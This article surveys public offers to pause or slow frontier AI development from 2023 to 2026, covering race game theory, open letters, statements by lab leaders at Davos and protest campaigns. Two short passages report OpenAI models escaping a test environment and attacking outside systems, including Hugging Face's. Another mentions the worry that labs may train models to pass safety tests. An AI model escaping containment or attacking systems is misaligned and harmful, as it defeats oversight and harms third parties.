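# Public offers to pause or slow frontier AI if rivals do the same, 2023 to 2026

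## What counts as an offer to pause if rivals do

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI of its day, together with the work of building its successors. Since 2023, heads of AI companies, politicians, officials and campaigners have said in public that they would slow or halt this work if their competitors, China or the United States did the same. Some said it in one sentence on a stage, others wrote it into company policy, and their promises differ greatly.

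The companies that build frontier models are called labs. The Western labs whose leaders figure most in the debate are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of Chinese ones that take turns in the lead. In September 2026 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated that China's open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run) were four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that the gap could grow to nine months, partly because of American export controls. By either figure, Chinese labs would have time to catch up if they kept working while American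 labs stopped for a year.

### Why a frightened lab keeps going

Suppose two labs, A and B, each choose between pausing and racing. The scores below are invented, and higher is better. Each pair lists A's score first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A lab that races while its rival pauses takes the market and the lead (4). If both pause, both are safer and neither falls behind (3). If both race, both face the danger and neither gains a lead (1). A lab that pauses alone still faces the danger, because its rival keeps building, and also loses its position (0).

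Lab A does better by racing whatever lab B does, getting 4 rather than 3 if B pauses and 1 rather than 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the real labs.

If A promises to pause no matter what, B races and gets 4. If A promises to pause if and only if B pauses, B can no longer get 4 and must choose between 3 (pause together) and 1 (race together), so B does better by pausing. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda, gives the general result that a conditional commitment, unlike an unconditional one, is enough to solve the dilemma. But B must believe that A will keep its word, and A must be able to see what B is doing.

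The score of 4 for racing alone is open to dispute. A state that expects uncontrolled AI to ruin the winner along with everyone else might score it at 2. Each side then does best by matching what the other does, so a mutual pause and a mutual race can both last. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls this situation Trust. It uses Preemption for situations where a race is the only stable outcome, which is most likely in its model when the rivals are nearly level. The paper also quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which objects that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The objection holds in both situations, since pausing alone scores 0 in both, but under Trust it is a reason to offer to pause if China does, because a mutual pause can last.

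Under some payoffs, even a joint pause is unattractive. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two reckless players earn 2 points each per round and two careful players earn 1 each, but recklessness adds to the risk of disaster as the race goes on. Over the whole race, two careful players can expect 59 points each, and two reckless players can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Joint care therefore gives a higher expected score only if the risk of disaster is above about 13 percent. Someone who puts that risk at 2 percent has no reason to want a joint pause, whatever rivals do.

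Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find something similar when two firms choose a speed instead of a yes or no. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the further the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it, the more likely a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the danger is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels, either racing or mutual restraint can last, and when the danger is high, mutual restraint is stable but all-out racing is not. At intermediate levels, a leader cannot get the better outcome just by slowing down. In one worked case, a leader who slows while the rival keeps racing earns 0.3396, against 0.3448 for racing from the start, a small loss but enough to make a profit-seeking firm race.

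### An offer, and four things that resemble one

A conditional offer is a statement that the speaker will pause or slow frontier AI development if named others do the same. A statement doesn't count if it leaves out the speaker's own action or doesn't make that action depend on what the others do.

| Kind | Invented example | What the speaker owes |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional offer | "We will stop training larger models if our three biggest rivals stop too." | A stop, once the rivals stop |
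| Appeal | "Every lab should stop training larger models for six months." | Nothing of their own |
| Wish | "I would prefer it slower." | Nothing |
| Unilateral step | "We are holding our new model back for three months, whatever others do." | The delay, starting now |
| Refusal that cites rivals | "We can't stop, because our rivals won't." | Nothing |

Of these statements, the refusal is the easiest to mistake for an offer. "We can't stop, because our rivals won't" means that the speaker will carry on if rivals do. Few people dispute that position, and even the campaign group PauseAI (2024) accepts that nobody can expect a country or company to stop training for long while others go on. But it does not follow that the speaker would stop if rivals stopped, because there may be other reasons to continue, such as investors or a belief that the danger is slight. Listeners tend to assume, out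 of politeness, that the speaker would stop. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, faced a question at Davos about what he would do in that case.

One text can combine unilateral and conditional steps. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), by the head of Anthropic, sets out a three-step plan. In the first step, Anthropic lets in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access like that of employees. The second step requires coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third requires coordination with authoritarian governments. Only the first step commits Anthropic to act whether or not others do.

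Some conditional offers outside AI specify all their terms. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, an American state commits to give all its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have made the same commitment. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* contains a similar draft pledge for individual staff, under which signers would stop working on AI advancement for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier lab signed, but it does not yet specify N or K.

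### Pause, slowdown, pacing

A pause stops the training or release of more capable models for a stated or open-ended period. A slowdown continues development at a deliberately lower speed. Pacing is the 2026 term for a slowdown that gives safety work and outside checks time to keep up, without halting training. The term spread through a July 2026 open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories asked the US government to support work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the signatories did not ask for a stop or a pause.

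On Fudenberg and Koh's scale, where 1 is racing and 0 is pausing, pacing in the steady state means moving exactly as fast as safety does. Daniel Eth, quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to the back. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow to 85. Häggström had earlier put the reduced speed at 50, but judged Amodei less ambitious after reading the first concrete offer, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones.

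An offer to slow down is different from an offer to pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and in the same paragraph argued for slowing down. Listing it as an offer to pause would be wrong.

### Six questions

Anthropic has written that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", a line that Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes with approval. Public statements seldom get that far, and a fair reading also has to ask who is talking. Six questions cover the ground:

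1. Who speaks, and whom can they bind?
2. What act do they promise?
3. Whose matching act do they require?
4. How would anyone check it?
5. How long would it last?
6. What have they written down or begun?

In an invented example, the head of Larkfield, an American lab, says on a podcast, "If every major lab stopped training bigger models, the Chinese ones included, and we could confirm it, we'd stop too."

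This is a real conditional offer. It more or less answers the first two questions but barely addresses the other four. The speaker can bind Larkfield, at least until the board or a successor decides otherwise. The promised act is to stop training bigger models, which leaves Larkfield free to release what it has already trained and to improve small models. The matching act must come from "every major lab", but the speaker doesn't list the labs, so Larkfield could always point to another one that has not stopped. The speaker wants confirmation but names no method or inspector. The offer has no stated duration and is not in writing.

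The fourth question matters because labs hold models that outsiders have not seen. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A longer delay lets a cheat build a bigger lead before anyone responds. When the danger is moderate, restraint survives only if the delay stays below a certain limit. Embedded evaluators are one way to shorten the delay.

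### What the condition does to the price

The more rivals that must agree before a lab pauses, the lower the expected cost of its offer. Suppose pausing would cost the lab $10 billion, and each rival agrees with probability one half, independently of the others. If the offer depends on one rival, its expected cost is $5 billion. If it depends on six, the chance that all agree is (1/2)^6, or 1 in 64, and the expected cost falls to about $156 million.

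Independence is a strong assumption, though, because labs watch one another. Suppose the first rival has a 50 percent chance of agreeing and each yes raises the next rival's chance by ten percentage points, so that the sixth is certain to agree once the other five have. All six then agree about 15 percent of the time, and the expected cost is $1.5 billion, nearly ten times the earlier figure. If the six all make the same decision, the expected cost is $5 billion again.

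There are reasons to expect some such link. A single accident can frighten everybody at once. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as though the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets had happened to it. Promises can also encourage other promises. In a simulated public goods game, Flores and Han (2024), in *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives*, found that players who could adjust to how many others had committed cooperated more, even without rewards or punishments. Krellner and Han (2023), in *Words are not Wind*, modelled players who think badly of a defector only if the parties had committed to cooperate, and cooperation became stable. Both models use very simple agents, so I would rely on them for the direction of the effect but not its size. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace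 the Frontier, Part 2*, hopes for the same effect between states and wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the intention is serious.

Expecting a rival to pause can also make a lab less likely to pause. In the payoff table, a lab has the most to gain by racing when it is sure its rival will pause regardless. If enough labs think this way, the true odds that rivals pause are worse than 1 in 64. Either way, the expected cost of $156 million assumes that the offer changes nobody's mind. A speaker who makes the offer in earnest is trying to raise those odds, which would also raise the expected cost.

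### A pause that a test result sets off

A lab can also tie a pause to its models' capabilities. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the best-known scheme of this kind. Labs test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes or developing biological weapons. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and holds back similar models and related publications. The other labs learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models. The developer then contains the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes only when the models reach a safety threshold, which might be higher than the one that triggered the pause.

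Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause. In the loosest, labs pause voluntarily under public pressure, whistleblowers are the only check, and each lab decides for itself when to resume. In the second, the labs sign a contract, police one another and decide together when to resume. In the third, which they find most promising in the near term, a shared auditor tests every lab's models and gives permission to resume. In the fourth, which they would eventually like to see, the law requires labs to pause and a regulator is in charge.

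When labs offer to pause only if all their rivals do, one holdout releases the rest from their offers. A pause triggered by a test starts only when a model fails, however worried the labs are, so it depends heavily on where the danger threshold is set, which Alaga and Schuett leave open. They also worry that labs will train models to pass the tests, or that a leading lab will trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back competitors. Rivals still matter under this approach, since a lab may accept a shared auditor only if its main competitors do.

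The risk under American antitrust law depends on the form the pause takes. Felstead sees little risk in voluntary pauses, because there is no agreement to challenge, but serious risk in a contract between labs, which a court might treat as an illegal deal to restrict output. The shared auditor falls in between, and a statutory duty to pause would mostly remove the problem. Felstead argues that commitment, notification, verification and penalties make a pause hold, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that competitors had made a deal.

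## Open letters that asked every lab to stop or slow together

The best-known appeals to halt or slow frontier AI are three open letters. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published one in March 2023 and another in October 2025. Employees of AI companies published the third, "Pacing the Frontier", on July 28, 2026.

| | March 2023 | October 2025 | July 2026 |
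|---|---|---|---|
| **Request** | Stop training systems beyond GPT-4 | Prohibit superintelligence | Develop tools for slowing down |
| **Who must act** | All AI labs, or else governments | Unspecified | The US government, with other countries |
| **Means of checking** | "Verifiable", but no method | None | Left for the new tools |
| **Duration** | At least six months | Until scientists agree and the public supports it | None, since nobody has to slow down yet |
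| **Signers' own promise** | None | None | None |

### The letter of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most advanced model, in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated March 22, called on "all AI labs" to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium".

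The letter gave no measure of "more powerful". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published a few days later, suggested using the amount of computation in a training run but gave no figure. It also described the key actors as a very small group without listing them. Nobody had the job of inspecting the labs or deciding when the pause should end. The letter was more specific about how to use the time. Labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, outside experts would audit them, and all other AI research could continue.

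The letter also quoted OpenAI, which had written in February 2023 that at some point it may be important for the most advanced developers "to agree to limit the rate of growth of compute", meaning the computing power used to create new models. "That point is now," the letter added. OpenAI's statement was closer to a conditional offer than anything the signers wrote, because it was about a joint limit on companies like OpenAI. But it didn't commit OpenAI to anything, since it said only that such an agreement "may" be important "at some point".

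The institute's staff believed that the labs "themselves would like a pause" but kept going because of competition, and that a public commitment by all of them would remove this pressure. A pledge that took effect once every lab on a list had signed would have solved this prisoner's dilemma, much like the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact between American states. The institute instead collected signatures from individuals, eventually reaching 31,810.

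The signers included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and, as Fortune (2023) reported, Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI. The institute's staff had written the letter in consultation with experts such as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the other signers first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. Pranksters added some false names before the institute tightened its checks.

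Some of the letter's real signers did not mean it literally. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he took the letter "spiritually, not literally", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. He wanted to hold back the release of AI to about a hundred million people without outside review. When Senator Cory Booker said that nobody was going to pause, Marcus agreed and said he had signed to draw attention to the problem. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how many people expected, or even wanted, the halt the letter called for.

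No lab stopped. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder and the letter's organiser, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected the letter to stop them, and that executives had carried on because they were in a "race to the bottom". In the week the letter came out, a policy group asked the US Federal Trade Commission to block new GPT releases, and UNESCO urged governments to adopt its framework for AI ethics.

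### What Pichai and Altman answered

Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, discussed the letter on the podcast Hard Fork at the end of March. Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development* that the hosts asked him why he couldn't simply email his engineers and tell them to pause. Pichai replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" He saw no effective way to do it "without getting governments involved".

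Pichai explained why Google would not stop alone but did not say what it would do if the others stopped, so his answer was a refusal that cited rivals rather than an offer. He added, reasonably, that a joint pause needs someone to enforce it. The letter had named governments as the fallback, so he and its signers were not far apart on that point.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave a different kind of answer. Speaking at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on April 13, he said that an early version of the letter had wrongly claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he said, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023). At the Senate hearing in May he added that OpenAI had no plans to start in the next six months. (The transcript prints this answer under the name of Senator Josh Hawley,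 who had asked the question.)

Six months from the date of the letter ended in late September 2023, and six months from the hearing ended in mid-November. If Altman's account was right and OpenAI trained nothing else more powerful than GPT-4, the company did roughly what the letter asked without pausing anything, because it had no successor in training. Altman was describing a schedule that he could change and outsiders could not check. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept extending GPT-4, for example with plugins that let it take actions for users. Altman said this work raised "all sorts of safety issues" that the letter had left out, and a halt on training the next model would not have addressed them.

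Altman also rejected the form of the request, telling the senators that he opposed a "calendar clock pause" and favoured audits and safety standards that a model must pass before training. He expected that OpenAI might one day need to stop because it had found something it didn't understand, but he saw no such reason yet. In this answer, he didn't make stopping depend on what rivals did. The stop he described resembles a pause triggered by a test result, except that OpenAI would judge the result itself.

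Others thought the halt impossible or useless. Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, called it "not plausibly implementable", and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to warn about AI, objected that the research would happen in China if it didn't happen in America (Fortune, 2023). The institute replied that six months is too short for other countries to catch up. If Mozilla's 2026 estimate of a four-month gap is right, six months would now be enough.

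### Could anyone have used the six months?

Altman asked the senators whether everyone would pause for another six months once the first six were over. The objection is serious because a pause helps only if people do something during it that they could not do otherwise, and in 2023 the models that safety researchers most needed to study did not exist yet. In 2026, thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quoted a commenter who argued for waiting. The commenter said that a year's pause at GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would have changed nothing, but that AI agents now speed up safety research so much that six extra months "might decide how this goes".

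Defenders of the letter can answer that much of the work it called for did not need better models. The list included shared safety protocols, auditors, regulators with real powers, and the tracking of large pools of computing power. The institute admitted that this work would take longer than six months, but hoped a pause would create the political will to begin. This argument is fairly strong for building institutions and weaker for technical research. Three years later, the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wrote that the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow AI development deliberately. Starting earlier on tracking and auditing would presumably have helped, though people could also have done so without a pause.

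### What Musk's signature committed him to

Musk founded his own lab, xAI, before the date on the letter calling for a pause, though people often say he founded it a few months later. A Nevada business filing lists him as director of X.AI Corporation, founded on March 9, 2023, according to eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*. The letter is dated 13 days after that. The filing surfaced in April, and xAI launched publicly on July 12.

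When Musk signed, he already owned X.AI and could have offered to have it train nothing more powerful than GPT-4 for six months if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did the same. He made no such offer. He joined a call on "all AI labs", and when the labs ignored it, he had no commitment to keep. Even if every lab had complied, X.AI, a new company with no model, could still have hired staff, bought chips and trained models up to the level of GPT-4 during the pause, gaining six months on the leaders.

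Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, said on the day of xAI's launch that he looked "a little bit askance" at Musk's signature, Fortune (2023) reported. Hoffman was not neutral either, since he had co-founded a competing company, Inflection AI. In June 2023 Musk said that he had never thought anyone would agree to the pause. At an event on launch day he said that he would "press pause" on very advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, NBC San Diego reported. These remarks allow a kinder reading, in which Musk wanted everyone to stop but expected nobody to. He could then build a lab without contradicting himself, but his support for a pause would have been only a wish.

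"All AI labs" includes the signer's own, so the head of a lab who signs seems to accept that it should stop too. The fear of looking like a hypocrite might then discourage the signer from carrying on if every other lab stopped. But Musk signed as an individual, and the letter doesn't say what his company, X.AI, would do if, say, three of its four main rivals stopped. A conditional offer would specify what a rival such as Google would get in return for pausing.

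### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's next major appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which it describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It says the prohibition should stay until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Unlike the institute's earlier letter, it does not propose a six-month period, address the labs or refer to GPT-4.

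The prohibition reverses the burden of proof in the 2023 letter. The earlier pause could have ended after six months whether or not anyone had learned anything, while the prohibition would last until its supporters' conditions were met, possibly forever. But the statement does not specify who would impose the ban, how anyone would detect a breach, or who would judge whether scientists agree. It also sets no threshold at which a training run would violate the ban, so a lab could keep building larger models for years and maintain, perhaps sincerely, that none of them was superintelligence yet.

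The supporters were an unusually broad group, ranging from Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, to Susan Rice, who served in the Obama and Biden administrations. The Future of Life Institute also listed researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Hinton signed too, though he had thought the 2023 pause made no sense. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, counted five Nobel laureates and more than 50,000 signatures in late 2025. The total later reached 134,015, according to the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters.

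None of these letters produced a ban. In June 2026, when Anthropic urged labs to consider a coordinated pause, Dawn (2026) noted that earlier calls by AI researchers had met with "little success".

### The employees' letter of July 2026

"Pacing the Frontier" asked for much less and won much more support inside the labs. Its only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The signers wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They said society "may need the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

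The employees' letter does not ask anyone to slow down now, and its signers did not say that they or their employers would do so later. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, as saying "they don't want a pause". The signers wanted to be able to slow down if it became necessary. Their letter asks for a way to verify a pause, which nobody had when the 2023 letter demanded a verifiable one.

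The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, by the count in SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by August 2, according to Willison (2026). An early tally, which thezvi reproduced, compared the signers with the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share of employees who signed | Signers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 |
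| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 |

These were small minorities, but the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously absent.

Unlike Musk in 2023, Amodei ran a frontier lab when he signed, and Anthropic itself endorsed the letter. OpenAI also endorsed it, writing that at some point the world "will need to pace the rate of AI advancement" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. A company's endorsement carries more weight than an employee's signature, but both companies endorsed a request for tools, so either could refuse to use them without breaking its word. Amodei did not set out terms for Anthropic until September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

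The mild wording was partly deliberate. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape it, which makes the company's endorsement less surprising. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, accused the signers of "softpedaling" that danger. Thezvi thought the vagueness was worth accepting to get so many signatures. Some signers were blunter when writing for themselves. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that since nobody was willing to stop alone, "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Dean Ball thought that coordination between the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

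A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios. None of the three letters had led even one lab to pause training.

On August 4, *STATEMENT*, by member of Congress Gottheimer (2026), backed the employees' request that the government make a joint slowdown possible, and also called for mandatory rules. On September 3, five weeks after the employees' request, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote their own open letter, calling on the labs to work together to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

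## Campaigners' demand for a conditional promise, and the answers at Davos

In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. He asked DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, to state publicly that the company "will halt" its work on frontier models if every other major AI company agrees to halt too. *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025) reproduces the statement. None of the open letters had asked the head of a lab what the lab would do if its rivals stopped.

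### Two hunger strikes with different demands

Trazzi was supporting Guido Reichstadter, 45, who was already on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. Reichstadter's demand was unconditional. In a statement reproduced in *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, he called on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to "immediately stop their reckless actions" and to do all they could to end the race. On the first day of his strike, he delivered a letter for Dario Amodei asking him to stop developing the technology, according to TechSpot's *Activists launch hunger strikes outside DeepMind and Anthropic offices*.

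Reichstadter belongs to Stop AI, a group whose founding principle is that superintelligence is too dangerous ever to build. *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstader interviewed* contrasts this with PauseAI's position that nobody should build it until they can do so safely. Someone who thinks it is wrong to build the technology at all has little reason to ask a lab to stop only if the others do.

Amodei could give Reichstadter the obvious answer that Anthropic's rivals would carry on without it. Hassabis could not give Trazzi that answer, because Trazzi was asking what DeepMind would do if its rivals did stop. The demand's main strength is that it rules out this answer, and so separates a lab that would really like to stop from one that uses its rivals as an excuse. A lab can also make the promise without interrupting its work.

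The condition was easy to leave out when describing the demand. *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (Trazzi, 2025) is Trazzi's own account of the protest, given to Business Insider, but the summary above it described him as urging Hassabis to halt new model releases, without the condition that rivals do the same.

### What Hassabis told Bloomberg

Four months later, Hassabis answered a version of the question in Davos, Switzerland, where the World Economic Forum holds its annual meeting. On January 20, 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate for a pause in work on bigger models, "to give regulation time to catch up, to give society time to adjust", if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause.

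Hassabis replied, "I think so." Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* quotes his answer at length. Much of it describes his old dream that the best scientists would work together on the final steps to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can) once it was close. They would do so in an international body modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory that a group of mostly European states run jointly. He then said a pause "kind of needs international collaboration". If one company, one nation or even the whole West paused, it would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", if only on minimum standards. He added that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

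Trazzi had asked for a statement that DeepMind *will halt*, but Chang asked whether Hassabis would *advocate* a pause, and he said yes. Someone can advocate a pause without committing to stop, just as the head of an oil company can advocate a carbon tax and keep drilling until one passes. Chang's question supposed that everyone else was already willing to pause, and advocating a pause while refusing to join it would then look absurd, so it is fair to read some willingness to stop into Hassabis's answer. But Trazzi overstated that answer when he wrote that Hassabis had "finally agreed that he would pause if everyone else also paused".

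The qualifications make the offer even less clear. A global agreement on minimum standards might let every lab that met them keep building. A CERN for AI would also continue towards AGI, but more carefully and as a single project. Hassabis may have meant that a pause would come first and the joint project afterwards, but he didn't say so.

He also seems to doubt that a long pause would help. On another occasion he objected that chips and data centres would keep improving during a ten-year moratorium, so a talented programmer in a garage might end up with as much computing power as a data centre has today. "Random actors" would then replace the few leading labs, whose heads know one another. He also asked who would have monitored the moratorium. Both points are reasonable, and to address them an offer would need to set a duration, limit the stockpiling of chips and choose an inspector.

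Robert Wright, who writes the Nonzero newsletter, noted that AI safety advocates applauded Hassabis online. Wright thought the answer "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expected all the other players to agree any time soon. Hassabis risked little by making an offer on those terms. Wright still trusted him more than Amodei or Altman, because Hassabis had wanted international cooperation on AI for years. That record is some evidence that he was sincere, but his answer was still imprecise.

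### What Amodei said the same week

Amodei and Hassabis also appeared at Davos on "The Day After AGI", a panel chaired by Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist. The World Economic Forum published a transcript made by speech recognition software. In it, Hassabis suggests that "a slightly slower pace" might be good, so that society could get the transition right, and says that this "would require some coordination".

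Amodei agreed about the pace. He thought AI might outdo humans at everything within one or two years, while Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten. "I wish we had five to 10 years," Amodei said, and he asked why the labs couldn't slow down to Hassabis's timeline. When Minton Beddoes told him he could just slow down, he said he couldn't, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and it would be difficult to get "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down".

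Amodei wished for a slowdown but refused one, citing rivals. He then said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the contest would be between "me and Demis" rather than between two countries, and he was "very confident that we can work out" that one. Exponential View (2026), a technology newsletter, reported the remark as a claim that he and Hassabis could agree to move slowly if nobody else were involved. It added that Hassabis had said the same in private after dinner.

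This comes close to a conditional offer, but with an odd condition. Amodei wanted to deprive China of the chips it needed to keep up, rather than ask it to slow down in return. The American and British labs could then take their time. The US government controlled chip sales to China and was then moving towards allowing more. Amodei compared those sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. His sentence also leaves out OpenAI, xAI and Meta, which would still be competing however few chips China had.

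Slowing to Hassabis's timeline would mean a slowdown of about a factor of five, based on Amodei's figures. Amodei did not offer to slow Anthropic by that much. The first wait he proposed in writing, later in the year, was 14 days.

| Question | Hassabis to Chang | Amodei on the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks, and whom can they bind? | The head of a lab that belongs to Google | The head of an independent lab |
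| What act? | Advocating a pause | "Working out" the competition, apparently by slowing down |
| Whose matching act? | The whole world's | Google DeepMind's, once China can't buy the chips |
| How would anyone check it? | Not stated | Not stated |
| How long? | Not stated | Not stated |
| What is written or begun? | Nothing | Nothing |

The first row matters more for Hassabis than for Amodei. Google DeepMind builds the models used in Google's search engine and other products, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, answers to shareholders. Hassabis did not claim to speak for Google or Alphabet. Nobody at Davos asked whether Google would honour a pause that Hassabis had agreed to.

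At the end of the panel, Minton Beddoes suggested that everyone should hope for AGI to take a little longer. Either Hassabis or Amodei gave the much-quoted reply, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." The Forum's transcript, which the Forum warns may contain errors, attributes the line to Hassabis, while Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* attributes it to Amodei. Both men had already said something similar, so the attribution matters little.

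Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, described the week's message as "one of helplessness". It said the executives were stuck in a prisoner's dilemma and "crying out" for somebody to step in, just when the governments that could do so were falling out with one another. At the same meeting Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke of a "rupture" in the international order. Transformer's diagnosis is right about governments but too lenient on the executives. Each of them could have published the terms on which his lab would stop, instead of stopping alone or waiting for someone to step in. Minton Beddoes hinted at this in her closing remark, "you guys could do something about that".

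### From one hunger striker to three marches

Campaigners used Hassabis's answer to press the other labs. On February 28, 2026, more than 300 people marched in London from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta, according to PauseAI (2026), which organised the march with Pull the Plug and other groups. PauseAI called it the largest protest yet to focus specifically on AI. In its press release, it said that Hassabis would support a pause "in principle" and called on the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, to say the same. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, philh (2026), a participant, also understood this to be the official aim, and had mixed feelings about the event.

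Trazzi's own campaign, Stop The AI Race (2026), organised a march in San Francisco on March 21, past the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. A second march, originally planned for June 27, took place on July 11. The wording of the demand changed from one protest to the next, and some of the changes matter.

| Protest | Asked of | Promise sought | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 2025 | Hassabis | DeepMind will halt frontier development | All other major AI companies agree to halt |
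| London, February 28, 2026 | Altman, Amodei and other lab heads | Public support for a pause | The pause is global |
| San Francisco, March 21, 2026 | Musk, Altman, Amodei | Stop developing frontier models | Every other lab in the world credibly stops |
| San Francisco, July 11, 2026 | Hassabis, Amodei, Altman | Pause frontier development | Every other major lab in the world credibly pauses |

The crowds were small, though the counts are rough. One of the two sign-up pages for March 21 listed 38 people, but the other took anonymous registrations, so that figure is a poor guide to turnout. Organisers of the July march expected about 200 people from 13 groups. Sloan, who walked with them, put the crowd in the "low hundreds" in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026).

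Robin Sloan, a writer, joined the march because its demand was specific and the labs could conceivably meet it, which he thought rare for a protest movement. He would not have joined a march against AI in general. But about half the participants were expected to come from groups that oppose data centres. *You should come to The AI Protest*, an appeal to people who worry about AI but dislike protests, warned them that they would meet marchers with other complaints, such as data centres' water use. Because a single demand let these groups march together, the size of the crowd is weak evidence of support for a conditional pause.

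At the July march, Hassabis was again among the people campaigners wanted to persuade. In March the campaign had credited him with "the first step" and said of his Davos answer that "public pressure works", on the grounds that the answer came after the hunger strike. But Hassabis told Chang that his views were already on record, and he gave them because a journalist asked. The strike may have made the question more likely, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

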